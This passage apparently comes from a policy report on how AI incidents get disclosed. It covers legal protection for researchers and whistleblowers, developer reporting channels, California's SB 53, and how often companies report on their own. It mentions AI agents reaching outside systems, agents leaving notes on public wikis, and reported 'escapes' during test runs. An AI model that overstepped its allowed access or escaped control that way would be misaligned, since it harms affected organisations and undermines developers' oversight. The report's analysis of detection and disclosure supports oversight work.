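Outside researchers found the agents' messages on public wikis by reading pages that anyone could open, which carries little legal risk. A researcher who tests whether a stolen key still gives access to a restricted model takes more risk. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the federal hacking law. Research counts as good-faith if it is done to find and fix flaws while avoiding harm. Private companies aren't bound by that policy and can still sue.

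The researcher in the WorkOS case took a considerable risk by coming forward. He said that the break-in was an accident and that he had deleted the data. A prosecutor might accept that he acted in good faith, but WorkOS's customers could still ask why his tool had been able to reach the internet. If he were treated harshly, the next researcher in his position might wait to see whether anyone noticed before reporting the incident.

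The 2015 Act gives researchers some legal protection, because its definition of a private entity includes individuals. A person who sends a hospital an intruder's address should be protected from a lawsuit over sending it, but not from one over how they obtained it.

Developers' own policies fit AI incidents poorly. OpenAI's policy on assigning identifiers to software flaws covers technical weaknesses in its products and aims for a first reply within three business days. It excludes jailbreaks and other problems with model behaviour, which researchers are told to report through separate channels. Someone who found an AI agent's notes on a public website would have to work out which channel applied. A developer could help by accepting all reports of its models' activity on outside systems at one address, and by promising not to sue people who report in good faith or suspend their accounts.

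California gives employees stronger protection, but only for a narrow set of warnings. SB 53, the state's law on frontier models, forbids developers to retaliate against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies when these staff report a danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or report what they reasonably believe is a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reports a monthly update.

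An employee who thought Anthropic had mishandled the April access to Mythos would struggle to meet that test, because nobody appears to have been harmed. A contractor's employee, who might have seen the access first, would not be covered. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not a direct warning to the hospital or bank that needs to act. In the EU, protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act has applied since August 2026, but it also requires a breach of the law to report.

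The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, comes closer to addressing the problem. It would protect people who report security lapses that could let someone obtain advanced AI by theft or other means. That would plausibly include reports that an unauthorized person had obtained a contractor's login, even if the whistleblower couldn't show that a catastrophe might follow.

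### Whether voluntary disclosure works

In six of the 14 cases in the table of dates, the organisation responsible alone gave the first public account. Victims probably gave the first account in two cases, and journalists or outside researchers in three. In one case Epoch AI and its tester both published, and in the remaining two the first source is unclear. Anthropic's July review is the best example of voluntary disclosure working, because the two victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing.

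But all six accounts came after Hugging Face had caught OpenAI's agents and OpenAI had admitted it. OpenAI set up its disclosure page only after the attack, and by mid-October the page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May and June. So far, companies have voluntarily disclosed incidents mainly after somebody else detected one. Disclosure has since become faster, and the October cases were disclosed within weeks instead of months, though they were minor and inside OpenAI.

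The count excludes cases that companies kept to themselves, so it can't show how often they disclose. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. OpenAI's 19 incidents and its 100 or more notices also aren't comparable, because one incident may involve many organisations and some notices may concern trivial contact.

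The cases only weakly support the idea that legal protection would have brought earlier warnings. The longest delays occurred because companies weren't looking or didn't understand what they saw, and immunity from lawsuits doesn't fix either problem. A duty to search would address both more directly. Protection might matter more for the content of what companies write than for its timing, and the privilege study found the damage in the content.

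An outside auditor could settle much of this question by taking a random sample of a developer's test runs, identifying those in which a model reached outside systems, and checking which of these the company had recognised, reported to the affected party and published. The case for a legal duty to disclose would be considerably weaker if the auditor found few incidents that the company hadn't already disclosed. If staff had flagged many incidents that lawyers then held back, better monitoring would not be enough to fix the problem. The auditor would also need the date of the first alert in each case, including alerts that staff dismissed, because a company that measures its reporting time from when it became certain will look prompt even if the first alert came much earlier.
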